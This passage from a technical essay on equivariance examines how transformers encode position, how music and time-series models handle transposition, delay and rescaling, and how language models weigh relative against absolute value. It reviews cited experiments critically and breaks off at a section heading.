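They also tested the claim by giving RoMAE ten identical values at random positions between 0 and 50 and training it to report the positions. With the learned token, the mean squared error was between 0.003 and 0.062, depending on model size. Without it, the error was about 200, close to the 208 expected from always answering 25. But this comparison adds little to the proof, because when all the inputs are identical, attention averages identical vectors and gives the same result for any set of weights. Without the learned token, the model would have failed under any encoding that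 acts only on the attention scores, even an absolute one.

### Position code or softmax normalisation?

If a model's attention weights change with the number of keys, the model may have an absolute code, or the change may come only from the normalisation. Suppose a tester compares the logarithm of the attention weights with a *uniform causal prior*, which gives each of the i available tokens a weight of 1/i, and finds that the prior explains 27% of the variance (R² = 0.27) both before and after training.

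More than a quarter of the variance in attention would then be associated with absolute position. But a model with no position code can also produce this number. The log weight is ℓᵢⱼ − log Zᵢ, and if the scores are random, log Zᵢ is roughly log i plus a constant. If every query-key pair in a long text counts equally, log i has a variance of 0.25. Random scores with a standard deviation of about 0.8 then give an R² of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.68), or 0.27. The identical value before training would also favour this explanation, since an untrained model has not learned to represent anything. Training could still have added a position code, however. If training spread the scores further apart, normalisation alone would explain a smaller share of the variance, and a learned dependence on position could have made up the difference.

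Comparing two weights of the same query is more informative, because the normalisation cancels:

aᵢⱼ / aᵢₕ = exp(ℓᵢⱼ − ℓᵢₕ)

When all attention scores are equal, the weight on each token falls from 1/5 at the fifth token to 1/100 at the hundredth, but the ratio between the weights on any two earlier tokens is 1 at both positions. If a tester moves a passage to a later position by adding text in front of it, and the ratios within the passage stay the same, the change in the weights is due to normalisation. If the ratios change, the scores themselves have changed, either because the model represents absolute position or because the added text has altered the meaning of the words. Repeating the test with several unrelated texts in front would help to distinguish these causes.

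Normalisation can also create an absolute position code in the next layer. Suppose a head scores all tokens equally, and the start token's value vector has a 1 in an entry where every other token has a 0. At the i-th token, the head then writes 1/i into the residual stream, and later layers can use this number as a position. The number is precise only near the beginning, because it changes by 0.033 between the fifth and sixth tokens but by only 0.0001 between the hundredth and the next. Models can evidently learn to extract position in some such way, since Sinha and colleagues cite earlier work in which causal transformers without position encoding performed adequately.

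An experiment by Marro and colleagues suggests that trained models use the total weight of a group of tokens as a quantity. They asked Llama 3 how many fruits the sentence "apple apple apple apple" mentions, and gradually reduced each word's duration, a factor that multiplies its contribution to the softmax. The model's answer varied among 4, 3, 2 and 1, though the number of tokens never changed. Counting repeated words differs from tracking position, but a head that writes 1/i would rely on the same kind of signal.

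Ruscio and colleagues tried to measure how much each source contributes in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with RoPE. For every head, they predicted the attention scores from distance alone, with a separate parameter for each distance, and then added the two absolute positions as predictors. R² rose by only 0.012 to 0.018 on average, and in a Llama model the increase was about the same for random tokens as for natural text. The increase was concentrated at the start of the window and faded much as the signal 1/i would. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it was 0.30 for the first five positions and 0.003 for those after the two-hundredth.

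When researchers removed the causal mask, so that every token attended to the same number of keys, 64 to 91 percent of the dependence on absolute position disappeared. They attribute this share to the softmax denominator and the rest to position information in the residual stream. Some of the rest comes from the start token, since replacing its embedding in the 3-billion-parameter Llama removed 40 percent of the remaining dependence at the first five positions. In a test on a smaller Llama, deleting the single direction in the residual stream that best predicted position made almost no difference, so the position information is probably spread over many directions.

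The attribution to the denominator is harder to interpret than these percentages suggest. According to the paper, the measure uses the scores before the softmax, which the denominator cannot affect within the same layer. In the first layer, removing the mask cannot change these scores at all. Yet the reported reduction in Qwen is at least 70 percent in every layer, so the measured values may include the normalisation. If they do, much of the dependence comes only from dividing by more terms. If the values really are scores before the softmax, the mask can have influenced them only through the residual stream, and the models do contain a weak absolute code. Removing the mask also makes a model compute in a way it never did in training, as Ruscio and colleagues acknowledge. They don't connect the measured dependence to a definite effect on the models' predictions.

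## Transposing and delaying music

Relative position encoding makes a language model insensitive to shifts in position numbering, but it does not make a music model insensitive to transposition or delay. Transposing a melody changes each note's pitch, and delaying a piece by two seconds changes each note's encoded onset time, but neither changes the order of the notes. A music model therefore has to get equivariance to these changes from its embeddings, architecture or training.

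### Learning intervals by multiplication

In 2018, Lattner and colleagues used a *gated autoencoder*, a network that multiplies its inputs together, to learn intervals from absolute pitches. To see why multiplication helps, let x_p be 1 if pitch p sounds now and y_q be 1 if pitch q sounds next. The sum

Σ_p x_p · y_{p+4}

counts the upward steps of four semitones, whatever pitches they start from. A single weighted sum of the x and y values can't do this. Whatever the weights, the scores for C–E and D–F♯ add up to the same total as the scores for C–F♯ and D–E, because both totals contain the same four notes. The two steps of four semitones therefore can't both score higher than the other two.

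The gated autoencoder learns which products to form. If x now stands for the notes of the preceding eight time steps and y for the notes of the next one, it computes a code of 64 numbers:

m = σ(W₁ σ(W₀(Ux · Vy)))

U, V, W₀ and W₁ are learned matrices, the dot multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and σ squashes each number into a fixed range. The network then runs the computation in reverse to rebuild y from x and m.

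To keep absolute pitch out of m, Lattner and colleagues changed the usual training. They compute m from the original notes, transpose x and y by the same random amount of up to 30 semitones, and train the network to rebuild the transposed y from the transposed x and the original m. In the example from the first section, the network would compute m from 60, 64, 67 and the next note 72. It would then receive 62, 66, 69 and that m, and should produce 74, so an m that recorded "72" would give the wrong answer.

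They tested the codes on Mozart piano sonatas by listing all the intervals between x and y and predicting the list from the ten most similar examples. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted intervals that are correct with the share of actual intervals found. The learned codes scored 76.7 on the original music and 77.3 after random transpositions of up to two octaves. Transposition lowered the score for the raw notes from 50.6 to 37.4, below the 40.1 from always predicting every interval. The raw notes worked better before transposition because the sonatas use a limited range of keys and registers, so particular pitches tend to go with particular intervals.

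Lattner and colleagues also report that intervals leading to the same note name, such as +8 and −4, have similar average codes, and take this as a sign that the network learned octave equivalence. This evidence is weaker because each example counts towards the average of every interval it contains, so intervals that often occur together share many examples and will have similar averages anyway. Piano music often doubles notes at the octave, which would make intervals such as +8 and −4 occur together.

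Computing the code m requires y, so m describes a step that has already happened. To predict the next step, Lattner, Grachten and Widmer (2018) added a recurrent network in *A Predictive Model for Music Based on Learned Interval Representations* that predicts the next code from the past ones. The autoencoder then applies the predicted code to the recent pitches. This is a learned version of the relational rule in the first section, which adds an interval to the last pitch.

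They compared this model with an ordinary recurrent network on sequences that repeat a fragment of melody at changing pitches, for example four semitones down and then eight up. Each model received the first 64 time steps and then continued to step 512 from its own outputs. The interval model got 99.43 percent of the pitches right, while the ordinary network, which had almost four times as many parameters, got 41.38 percent. Both had received randomly transposed input throughout training, so augmentation alone didn't teach the ordinary network to copy and shift. The test fragments were new, but the ten patterns of transposition were the same as in training, and every fragment fitted into the 16 steps that the models had direct access to. Most of the interval model's failures were timing errors of one step when the transposition was due to change.

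The advantage nearly disappeared on real folk songs. The interval model's average loss was 2.779 bits per note, compared with 2.805 for the ordinary network and 2.788 for the best earlier general-purpose network, which also used absolute pitches. Combining two models' predictions reduced the loss further, to 2.724 for the two absolute models and 2.656 for the interval model combined with the earlier network. A purely relational code lacks information about a song's home note and pitch range, and Lattner and colleagues suggest that an absolute model is better at remembering the home note and keeping predictions in a plausible range.

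The gated autoencoder can learn other relations. *Modeling Musical Structure with Artificial Neural Networks* (Lattner, 2019) describes experiments in which it inferred a change from one pair of fragments and applied it to a new fragment. The changes included transposing along a scale, halving the tempo and playing the notes backwards.

### Relative features in transformers

A transformer's embeddings can encode musical distance. *Moonbeam* (Guo and Dixon, 2025), a music transformer pretrained on 81,600 hours of MIDI data, does this with *Fundamental Music Embedding*, which uses sines and cosines instead of a table of unrelated vectors. In simplified form, pitch p becomes a set of pairs (cos ωp, sin ωp) with different speeds ω. Transposing by c semitones rotates each pair by the angle ωc, regardless of p, so the step from pitch 60 to 64 is the same rotation as the step from 62 to 66. The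 formula also covers pitches between the piano keys, for which a table would need new entries.

Moonbeam also changes the attention scores. Its *Multidimensional Relative Attention* works like rotary encoding, but the angle depends on a property of the note instead of its index in the sequence. Some heads rotate by onset time, and others by octave, note name, duration or loudness. If R(p) is the rotation for pitch p, and the query and key belong to notes with pitches p_m and p_n, the score is

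qᵀR(p_n − p_m)k

The rotation depends only on the interval. But q and k come from embeddings that contain the absolute pitch, and transposition changes those embeddings, whereas renumbering the positions in a text does not change its token embeddings. The same algebra therefore gives Moonbeam access to intervals without making it equivariant.

One can also build exact equivariance into the network, as *Music102* (Luo, 2024) does with a transformer that supplies chords to accompany a melody. Its symmetry group, D₁₂, acts on the twelve note names arranged in a circle. The group contains twelve rotations, which are transpositions, and twelve reflections, which exchange up and down. Because a circle has no ends, transposition can't move a note out of range, as it can with MIDI pitches. Reflections are a stronger assumption than transpositions, however. Reflecting C, E, G around C gives C, A♭,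 F, which turns a major chord into a minor one. A model with this symmetry therefore has to treat major passages as mirror images of minor ones, even where composers treat them differently.

### The equivariance loss

The Equivariant Music Transformer (EMT), which Guo and Dixon published in August 2026, adds an incentive for equivariance to the training objective. It represents each note as an event (o, p, d, i, v), giving its onset, pitch, duration, instrument and velocity (the MIDI term for loudness). A piano C that starts at 1 second and lasts half a second might be (1.0, 60, 0.5, piano, 80). Moving it up two semitones and delaying it by 1.5 seconds gives (2.5, 62, 0.5, piano, 80). EMT predicts onsets as absolute times, so the correct prediction for the next onset is also 1.5 seconds later.

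During training, the model processes every sequence twice, once in its original form and once after a random shift T. Half of the shifts change either pitch or time, and the other half change both. Pitch moves by up to 12 semitones in either direction and time by up to 5 seconds. If p_i is the prediction at position i for the original and p_i^T the prediction for the shifted sequence, the objective is

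L_total = L_NTP + λL_equiv

L_equiv = average over i of KL(sg(p_i) ‖ T⁻¹(p_i^T))

L_NTP is the usual next-token prediction loss, and T⁻¹ moves the second prediction back. The *stop-gradient*, sg, makes training treat p_i as a fixed target, so L_equiv pulls only the second prediction towards the first. The first can still change indirectly, because both passes use the same weights. Without the stop-gradient, the model could reduce L_equiv by making both predictions uninformative.

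This loss resembles *data augmentation*, which adds transformed copies of the training examples to the training data. Writing q for the shifted prediction after it has been moved back,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln p − Σ p ln q

The stop-gradient makes the first term constant, so only −Σ p ln q affects the weights. Augmentation instead uses −ln q(a), where a is the note that came next. The equivariance loss is, in effect, augmentation with the model's own predictions as labels. Suppose the model gives three notes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the original melody, and the first note comes next. For this example, augmentation pushes q towards certainty about the first note, while the equivariance loss pushes it towards 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Over many similar melodies, the two would have nearly the same effect if the original predictions were accurate.

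Guo and Dixon offer another explanation. They suspect that the equivariance loss lets the model recognise how far the input has moved, while augmentation presents the shifted music as an independent example. But with either loss, the network's second pass receives only the shifted notes, not the size of the shift. Less noisy labels would explain any advantage more simply.

The weight λ is also puzzling. Guo and Dixon say they set it to 0.001 because the KL divergence is numerically larger than the prediction loss. But in their results table, the KL values for their own models are between 0.05 and 0.29, and the prediction losses are between 0.85 and 0.91. On that scale, L_equiv would make up less than a thousandth of the total loss, which makes the large effects they report hard to explain. The training code may scale the two terms differently.

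### Features, augmentation and loss compared

Guo and Dixon trained five models with 96 million parameters on the cleaner part of Lakh MIDI, a large collection of music files. "Relative features" in the table below means Moonbeam's embedding and attention. The augmentation model uses the same second pass and random shifts as EMT. The scores are averages over 79 shifts of up to 24 semitones and 10 seconds.

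| Model | Prediction loss | Equivariance error | Top-1 agreement | Top-5 Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 0.912 | 0.286 | 0.820 | 0.566 |
| Relative features only | 0.889 | 0.290 | 0.709 | 0.605 |
| Relative features and augmentation | 0.853 | 0.069 | 0.901 | 0.704 |
| Equivariance loss only | 0.849 | 0.077 | 0.901 | 0.694 |
| EMT (relative features and equivariance loss) | 0.847 | 0.049 | 0.917 | 0.747 |

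Relative features alone improve prediction but not equivariance. The equivariance error is slightly higher than for the plain transformer, and the most probable token changes more often. This fits the algebra, since the features give the model intervals without removing the absolute pitches. However, when training includes shifted music, combining the features with the equivariance loss lowers the error from 0.077 to 0.049.

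Most of the improvement comes from training on shifted music in any form. Augmentation lowers the error from 0.290 to 0.069, which is 92 percent of the way to EMT's 0.049. EMT would be expected to have the lower error, because its training minimises the quantity that the error measures. The ranking scores are a fairer comparison, and EMT also leads there, but by less. Its lead in prediction loss is only 0.006, and almost all of that comes from onset and pitch, the attributes that the shifts change. The table also gives only one value per model, with no spread across repeated training runs. There is therefore strong evidence that training on shifted music helps, but little evidence that using the equivariance loss improves prediction more than augmentation does.

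According to the paper's text, the augmentation model has the second-lowest prediction loss, but in its table the model with the equivariance loss and no relative features ranks second. If the table is right, a plain transformer with the equivariance loss predicts slightly better than one with relative features and augmentation.

Guo and Dixon also claim that EMT generalises better to shifts it never saw in training. Their evaluation mixes familiar and new shifts, but most should be new. About 48 of the 79 shifts change both pitch and time. Each of these has a one-in-two chance of staying within the training limit of 12 semitones and the same chance of staying within the limit of 5 seconds, so about three quarters should exceed at least one limit. Separate scores for the new shifts would show whether the claim holds.

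### Does scale make music models less equivariant?

Guo and Dixon also tested a model they had not trained, the Anticipatory Music Transformer, introduced in the 2023 paper of the same name by Thickstun, Hall and colleagues. It comes in three sizes (128, 360 and 780 million parameters) and in versions saved at different points in training. Neither its features nor its training objective encourages equivariance. The next table shows Guo and Dixon's equivariance scores and the perplexities that Thickstun and colleagues measured on held-out music. *Perplexity* measures how hard the next note is for the model to predict, expressed roughly as a number of equally likely options, so lower is better.

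| Size | Training steps | Perplexity | Equivariance error | Top-1 agreement | Top-5 Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100,000 | 15.0 | 0.238 | 0.871 | 0.650 |
| Small | 800,000 | 12.4 | 0.292 | 0.855 | 0.620 |
| Medium | 100,000 | 12.1 | 0.397 | 0.835 | 0.594 |
| Large | 100,000 | 11.7 | 0.495 | 0.826 | 0.567 |
| Medium | 200,000 | 11.1 | 0.654 | 0.787 | 0.537 |
| Medium | 800,000 | 10.4 | 0.741 | 0.765 | 0.522 |
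| Large | 800,000 | not given | 0.813 | 0.790 | 0.526 |

The error grows with model size and training. Guo and Dixon conclude that equivariance does not emerge from scaling, and that larger models use their extra capacity to memorise absolute patterns. Their own models without an auxiliary loss also became less equivariant during training, even as their predictions improved.

The first six rows are ordered from highest to lowest perplexity, and all three equivariance scores get worse at every step. This is good evidence that, among these models, better prediction goes with less equivariance. It is weaker evidence of memorisation, because the perplexities come from held-out music, where storing training pieces would not by itself improve prediction. At least some of the absolute patterns the better models learned probably carry over to other pieces. Preferred keys and instrument ranges create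 such patterns in real music, so the ideal equivariance error is not zero.

On the other hand, training Guo and Dixon's own, smaller models on shifted music removed much of their error and improved prediction, so that error was not helping them predict. A similar experiment with 780 million parameters and the full dataset could show whether the same is true of the large Anticipatory model.

KL divergence also rises with a model's confidence, which probably inflates the trend. This is clearest at 800,000 steps, where the error rises from 0.741 for the medium model to 0.813 for the large one, even though the large model's predictions agree more often and their top-5 overlap is slightly higher. By those two measures, the medium model is the least equivariant of the three. At 100,000 steps, however, all the scores worsen with size, so confidence can't explain the whole trend.

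Some of the test inputs may also be inadmissible or unfamiliar for reasons unrelated to musical structure. In MIDI drum parts, the pitch number selects an instrument of the drum kit. Number 36 is a bass drum and 38 is a snare, so transposing a drum part up two semitones turns the bass drum into a snare. The Anticipatory model's data include drums, and Guo and Dixon don't mention leaving them untransposed. If they shifted the drums too, a model that had learned more about drum patterns should change its predictions more.

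Delaying a piece raises a problem similar to starting a sentence at position 101. Thickstun and colleagues count onset times from the beginning of each training sequence, so sequences that start with several seconds of silence are probably rare. Guo and Dixon use the same convention, but the second pass gives their augmented and equivariance-trained models many sequences that start late. Scoring only the notes after the first few bars, or comparing two delayed versions with each other, would help separate the effect of unfamiliar late starts from a failure to use time differences.

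### What listeners heard

Guo and Dixon also asked listeners to rate continuations by EMT and the medium Anticipatory model, this time training EMT on the full Lakh collection. Each model continued ten five-second prompts and versions of them shifted by at most 6 semitones and 1 second. Of 14 participants, 12 passed a screening test on recognising smooth transitions, and the analysis includes only their ratings.

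| Model | Smoothness, original | Smoothness, shifted | Enjoyment, original | Enjoyment, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMT | 3.18 | 2.98 | 3.02 | 2.72 |
| Anticipatory (medium) | 2.68 | 2.10 | 2.98 | 2.25 |

Ratings for EMT fell by 0.20 and 0.30, and those for the Anticipatory model by 0.58 and 0.73. The differences between these drops were statistically significant (p = 0.039 for smoothness and 0.008 for enjoyment). According to Guo and Dixon, the Anticipatory model often continued a shifted prompt incoherently at first, then gradually recovered. So the equivariance error corresponds to something people can hear, at least for this pair of models.

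The test doesn't show whether the equivariance loss caused the difference, because the two models also differ in architecture, input features and exposure to shifted music. All the shifts were within EMT's training range. A model trained with augmentation might have done equally well, but the listeners didn't hear one.

### Outputs and hidden states

Guo and Dixon write that standard music transformers map shifted inputs onto "uncorrelated representations". None of their scores supports this directly, because they all compare output distributions, and two quite different hidden states can produce the same output. The outputs themselves are clearly related. Once the shift is undone, the Anticipatory models' most probable token is the same at 76 to 87 percent of positions. Some of this agreement is expected, since the shift should not affect duration or instrument, but agreement is still 73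 to 86 percent for the tokens that the shift does change. With thousands of possible onset times and many possible pitches, unrelated predictions would rarely match that often. A standard transformer evidently tracks many musical relations, if only by repeating a recent note or starting the next note at the same time as the last.

Comparing hidden states requires a hypothesis about how they should change when music is transposed or delayed. Hawley (2026), in *Helping Music Co-Creation Agents 'Listen' Well*, builds such a hypothesis into the training of a small encoder, which turns pictures of music, with time on one axis and pitch on the other, into embeddings. One loss makes the distance between the embeddings of an excerpt and its shifted version grow with the size of the shift. Another encourages each kind of shift, in pitch or in time, to move the embedding in a consistent direction.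 A similar test of a trained transformer could check whether transposing by two semitones moves the hidden states in the same direction for every tune.

Such an arrangement doesn't guarantee that the relations musicians care about are easy to extract from the embeddings. A simple probe on Hawley's embeddings identified 18 percent of chords correctly, compared with 5 percent by chance. After Hawley added chord labels to the training, the figure rose to 54 percent.

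Hawley also points out that moving along a piece in time yields more of the same kind of material, while changing its pitch moves it into another register. A good predictor should therefore be closer to equivariant under delays than under transpositions. Guo and Dixon's averages combine the two kinds of shift, so they don't show whether the growing error of the larger models comes mainly from transpositions, where some of it may be justified, or from delays, where much less would be.

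## Shifting and rescaling numerical values

A forecasting model reads the past values of a time series, such as a shop's daily sales, and predicts the next ones. Like pitches, these values are ordered and can all move up by a constant, but they can also be rescaled, for example by counting sales in cents instead of dollars. Guo and Dixon's music transformers became much more equivariant only after training on shifted music, whereas forecasting systems usually get equivariance to both shifting and rescaling from simple arithmetic before and after the network.

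### Normalising each series

The usual method is *reversible instance normalisation*. Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, describe the steps. The program computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the input window, passes the scaled values to the network f, and then undoes the scaling:

x̃ = (x − μ)/σ, ŷ = σ f(x̃) + μ

The original method also has two learned constants that stretch and shift x̃, but Berthelier and colleagues found that they made almost no difference.

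The series 10, 12, 14 has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2, while 1000, 1200, 1400 has a mean of 1200 and a standard deviation of 200. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns both series into −1, 0, 1. If the network predicts 2 as the next value, reversing the scaling gives forecasts of 2 · 2 + 12 = 16 for the first series and 200 · 2 + 1200 = 1600 for the second.

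The same is true of any change from x to cx + d with c > 0. The mean becomes cμ + d and the standard deviation cσ, so x̃ stays the same and the forecast becomes cŷ + d. The network's output is invariant, and the whole pipeline is equivariant. This holds for any weights, including random ones, so passing this test does not show that the model learned the symmetry, just as passing a renumbering test does not show it for a model with rotary encoding.

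Because its inputs are shifted and rescaled, the network can't distinguish 10, 12, 14 from 1000, 1200, 1400, even when the original level would help predict the next value. Suppose a solar panel's output falls from 4 to 2 to 0 at dusk. The next value is 0, because output can't be negative. But the network receives 1, 0, −1, as it would for 104, 102, 100. If it continues the second series with 98, it has to continue the first with −2. A longer window would help, because it would include earlier nights.

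It is still hard to forecast well without some form of normalisation. In *Does Normalization Choice Matter for Causal Large Time-Series Models?* (2026), a model trained on raw values forecast worse than every normalised version, on all metrics and at all context lengths. Global normalisation, the older alternative to instance normalisation, uses one mean and one standard deviation for the entire training set, so it preserves differences in level between series. Berthelier and colleagues compared the two on customers and sensors that the model had not seen in training. When the model predicted 24 values from the previous 168, switching from global to instance normalisation reduced the mean squared error from 23.55 to 0.93 on electricity use and from 2.35 to 1.31 on solar power, but increased it from 6.51 to 7.30 on road traffic.

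### Where to compute the loss

During training, a program can compare the forecast with the true value either after undoing the scaling or before. Stepka, Potosnak and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models*, show that this choice determines how much each series counts. Let a be the offset and b the denominator used for scaling (the mean and the standard deviation, in the method above). If z is the scaled target and ẑ the network's output, then y = bz + a and ŷ = bẑ + a. The offset cancels in the difference, so for a loss that raises the error to the power p,

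|y − ŷ|ᵖ = bᵖ |z − ẑ|ᵖ

Since b doesn't depend on the network's weights, the gradient is also bᵖ times as large. If two series have equal scaled errors, one with a standard deviation of 100 counts 10,000 times as much as one with a standard deviation of 1 under squared error (p = 2), and 100 times as much under absolute error (p = 1). Converting a series from dollars to cents would therefore increase its influence on training.

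Computing the loss on z and ẑ removes the factor. Stepka and colleagues prove that multiplying each training series by any positive constant then leaves every gradient unchanged, so training follows the same course if the starting weights and the order of examples are the same. Programs often add a small constant to b to avoid dividing by zero, which makes this invariance approximate. The invariance is separate from the equivariance of the forecasts. The two ways of computing the loss lead to different weights, but the surrounding arithmetic makes the forecasts equivariant in both cases.

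Some losses, such as the negative logarithm of a model's output probability density, don't have the problem. Undoing the scaling divides the density by b, which adds the constant ln b to the loss and leaves its gradient unchanged. *A Comparative Study on How Data Normalization Affects Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) makes this point about Moirai, a forecasting model pretrained on many datasets.

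Stepka and colleagues surveyed 24 such *foundation models* and could classify 21. Of these, 14 compute the loss on the original scale and 7 on scaled targets. The problem is somewhat smaller than the count of 14 suggests because, according to the survey's notes, two of those models use a density loss, for which the scale doesn't matter, and two more divide the loss by the average size of the target.

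### Tests of scale-invariant training

Stepka and colleagues first trained a small transformer on three sine waves with standard deviations in a ratio of roughly 1 : 3.2 : 10. The model learned the largest wave about 50 times faster than the smallest when trained with squared error on the original scale, but learned all three at a similar pace when the targets were scaled. Giving the waves equal amplitudes also closed the gap. Rescaling the total gradient to a fixed length did not, because it leaves the waves' relative contributions within a batch unchanged. Adam, a common optimiser that adapts its step sizes, only narrowed the gap to about 10 times.

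They then used eight real datasets, including electricity, taxi and pedestrian data. In each run they multiplied half of the datasets by 10, and in a matching run they multiplied the other half instead. Under the original-scale loss, a dataset's average validation error was 26.8 percent lower when it was multiplied by 10. Under the scaled loss, the multiplication changed the error by less than 0.002 percent. Each dataset was compared with itself, so its difficulty can't explain the difference.

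The practical test was to pretrain four architectures with each loss, using the same data in the same order. The table shows results on GIFT-Eval, a collection of forecasting tasks. The score is a model's error divided by the typical error from repeating the last season, so lower is better.

| Architecture | Loss on original scale | Loss on scaled targets | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos2 | 1.782 | 1.495 | −16.1% |
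| Moirai-2.0 | 1.676 | 1.547 | −7.7% |
| TimesFM2.5 | 2.687 | 2.162 | −19.5% |
| PatchTST | 2.813 | 1.902 | −32.4% |

Scaled targets improved the score of every architecture on all six benchmarks. But the two architectures that gained the most on GIFT-Eval still did worse than repeating the last season, which scores 1.824. The models had at most 50 million parameters, so the size of the benefit for full-scale models is uncertain. In ordinary supervised training on less varied data, scaled targets gave the better score in 16 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of only 1.9 percent.

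A retailer who pays for every unsold item loses more from a 10 percent error on a popular product than on a rare one, so errors on large series can matter more, which the score in the table doesn't reflect. But Berthelier and colleagues measured squared error on the original scale, which gives large series more weight, and scaled targets still did better. The error fell from 0.93 to 0.59 on electricity and barely changed on traffic, from 7.30 to 7.27. Giving large series most of the weight in training evidently isn't always the best way to forecast even those series.

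### Series for which the level matters

Prabowo and Salim (2025), in *There is No "apple" in Timeseries*, use examples rather than experiments to argue that no single symmetry suits all time series. The sensitivity of a microphone or pressure sensor can drift, so relative changes in its signal are more informative than absolute values. But in energy load, traffic and physiology, the amplitude can indicate a surge in demand, congestion or an abnormal heartbeat. The effect of inverting a signal also depends on the domain. Inverting a sound wave makes no audible difference, but an inverted heart trace suggests that someone has swapped the electrodes, and an inverted temperature record is physically impossible. Prabowo and Salim therefore want training data to cover both the domains that need a given invariance and those that it harms.

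Berthelier and colleagues' results suggest that the domain alone doesn't determine whether instance normalisation helps. Energy load and traffic are both on Prabowo and Salim's list, yet instance normalisation greatly improved forecasts for electricity and worsened them for traffic. Berthelier and colleagues point out that the traffic series were already similar across sensors and dates, so there was little variation to remove. Electricity use probably varies much more between customers, so a network trained on raw levels would receive unfamiliar values when forecasting for a new customer.

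Normalising each series can hurt classification more than forecasting, because a classifier has no later step that restores the level. If two classes differ mainly in amplitude, normalisation removes the difference. *FIC-TSC* (2025) reports that instance normalisation did not help on most of the classification datasets tested.

A designer can also give the network the mean and standard deviation as additional inputs. Berthelier and colleagues describe an earlier model, the Non-stationary Transformer, that feeds these statistics into its attention layers. The network can then learn that solar output never falls below zero, but it is no longer guaranteed to be equivariant.

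### Relative value in language models

A language model that reads numbers in a prompt has no such normalisation step, but its response to a number may still depend on the numbers next to it. *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) tested this with eight imaginary slot machines in four fixed pairs. The average payoffs in the pairs were $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36, with a standard deviation of $1 for each machine. In each of 20 rounds, the model chose a machine from one pair and then saw what both had paid. Afterwards, it chose a machine from each of the 28 possible pairings without further feedback. The prompt always contained the full record of payoffs, so the model only had to compare averages to find the better machine.

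Adding $9 to both machines in the first pair doesn't change which is better, so the shift is admissible as long as the model chooses within pairs. It isn't admissible in the second phase, because the $18 machine is worse than the $21 machine from the next pair, but after the shift it pays $27 and is better. A model that has only recorded "better than its partner" will choose that machine with or without the shift. Köhler's hens faced a similar conflict between relative and absolute value, but neither of their choices was wrong. Here the task is to win as much money as possible, so the absolute value determines the right answer.

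Of the four models tested, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-70B learned the original pairs well enough for further analysis. The table shows how often they chose the better machine in two of the new pairings, over 30 runs. In the second condition, the record also showed how much more or less each machine had paid than its partner. In the third, the model had to estimate the payoff of both machines before choosing.

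| Model | Prompt | $21 over $18 | $33 over $18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Plain record | 17% | 90% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Record with comparisons | 3% | 63% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Estimates first | 97% | 100% |
| Llama-2-70B | Plain record | 50% | 87% |
| Llama-2-70B | Record with comparisons | 13% | 20% |
| Llama-2-70B | Estimates first | 80% | 97% |

When the record included the comparisons, Llama usually gave up $15 per round to play the machine that had won its original pair. This bias disappeared when the models estimated the payoffs first, so they could extract the absolute values from the same record, but the plain prompt evidently didn't lead them to do so.

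*Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2025) extended the work to five tasks and four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2-70B and Mixtral), with 1,200 runs in total. Stating the comparisons raised accuracy on the original pairs from 74.6 to 81.5 percent but lowered it on the later test of all pairings from 77.1 to 73.4 percent. With comparisons, the models chose the relatively better option more often than an ideal player would in four of the five tasks. The fifth task couldn't reveal the bias because it had no pairings in which the option with the higher relative value had the lower absolute value. In a version with only two pairs, GPT-4 chose the $21 machine over the $18 one in 1 of 57 valid runs.

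To describe the choices, Hayes and colleagues fitted a learning rule in which the value of a payoff is

v = (1 − ω) · absolute + ω · relative

Both terms run from 0 to 1. The absolute term is the payoff's position in the range of all payoffs so far, and the relative term is its position in the range of the current round's payoffs. The weight ω averaged 0.11 with the plain record and 0.26 with comparisons.

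Even a small weight ω on relative value can reverse a choice. On a range from $15 to $36, the absolute values of $18 and $21 are 0.14 and 0.29. Their relative values are 1 and 0, because the $18 machine was the better of its pair and the $21 machine was the worse of its pair. Ignoring the noise in the payoffs, the $18 machine is valued above the $21 machine once ω exceeds about 0.13, and above the $33 machine once ω exceeds about 0.42. The average fitted weights are too small for the second reversal, yet three of the four models strongly preferred $18 to $33 when the record included comparisons. Either ω was larger in that task, or something else added to the bias. The fitted rules also learned more from payoffs that confirmed earlier expectations, which favours the winner of each pair and may explain the extra bias.

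Hayes and colleagues also looked for both kinds of value in Gemma-7B, a model that was not trained for chat. They tested whether each of the 3,072 units in its final layer varied in activity with the difference in absolute or relative value between the two machines. With the plain record, 19 percent of the units tracked absolute value and 3 percent tracked relative value. With comparisons, 2 percent tracked absolute value and 72 percent tracked relative value. The wording of the record therefore changed the model's internal state as well as its answers. But the final layer also feeds directly into the model's answer, and units that only reflect the coming choice would correlate with relative value whenever the choices follow it, so the result doesn't show that the model encoded the payoffs relatively when it first processed them.

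All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and in the larger study they had to answer without explaining their choice. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) finds that newer models trained to reason tend to make rational choices between risky options, whether they read a description of the odds or a history of outcomes. Such models may estimate the payoffs without being prompted to, which would reduce the bias. This evidence is indirect, however, because the study tested choices about risk, not options learned in one pairing and offered in another.

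## Replacing familiar symbols with new ones

A tester can only relabel syllables and variable names, not shift them like pitches or prices, because they aren't numbers on a scale. Relabeling, such as changing A B A to C A C, preserves only which positions hold the same symbol. The most demanding replacements are *fresh symbols*, tokens that never appeared in the training task.

In 1999, the psychologist Gary Marcus and colleagues reported a test of this kind on infants. According to Weyde and Kopparti's *Modelling Identity Rules with Neural Networks*, seven-month-olds listened for two minutes to sequences with the pattern ABA, such as "la di la", or ABB, such as "la di di". The infants then heard both patterns in new syllables, such as "ba tu ba" and "ba tu tu", and behaved differently depending on whether the pattern was familiar. A simple recurrent network did not generalise to new syllables.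 Marcus concluded that networks need built-in symbolic operations to learn such rules, according to *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues, 2020).

### Weights that training never changes

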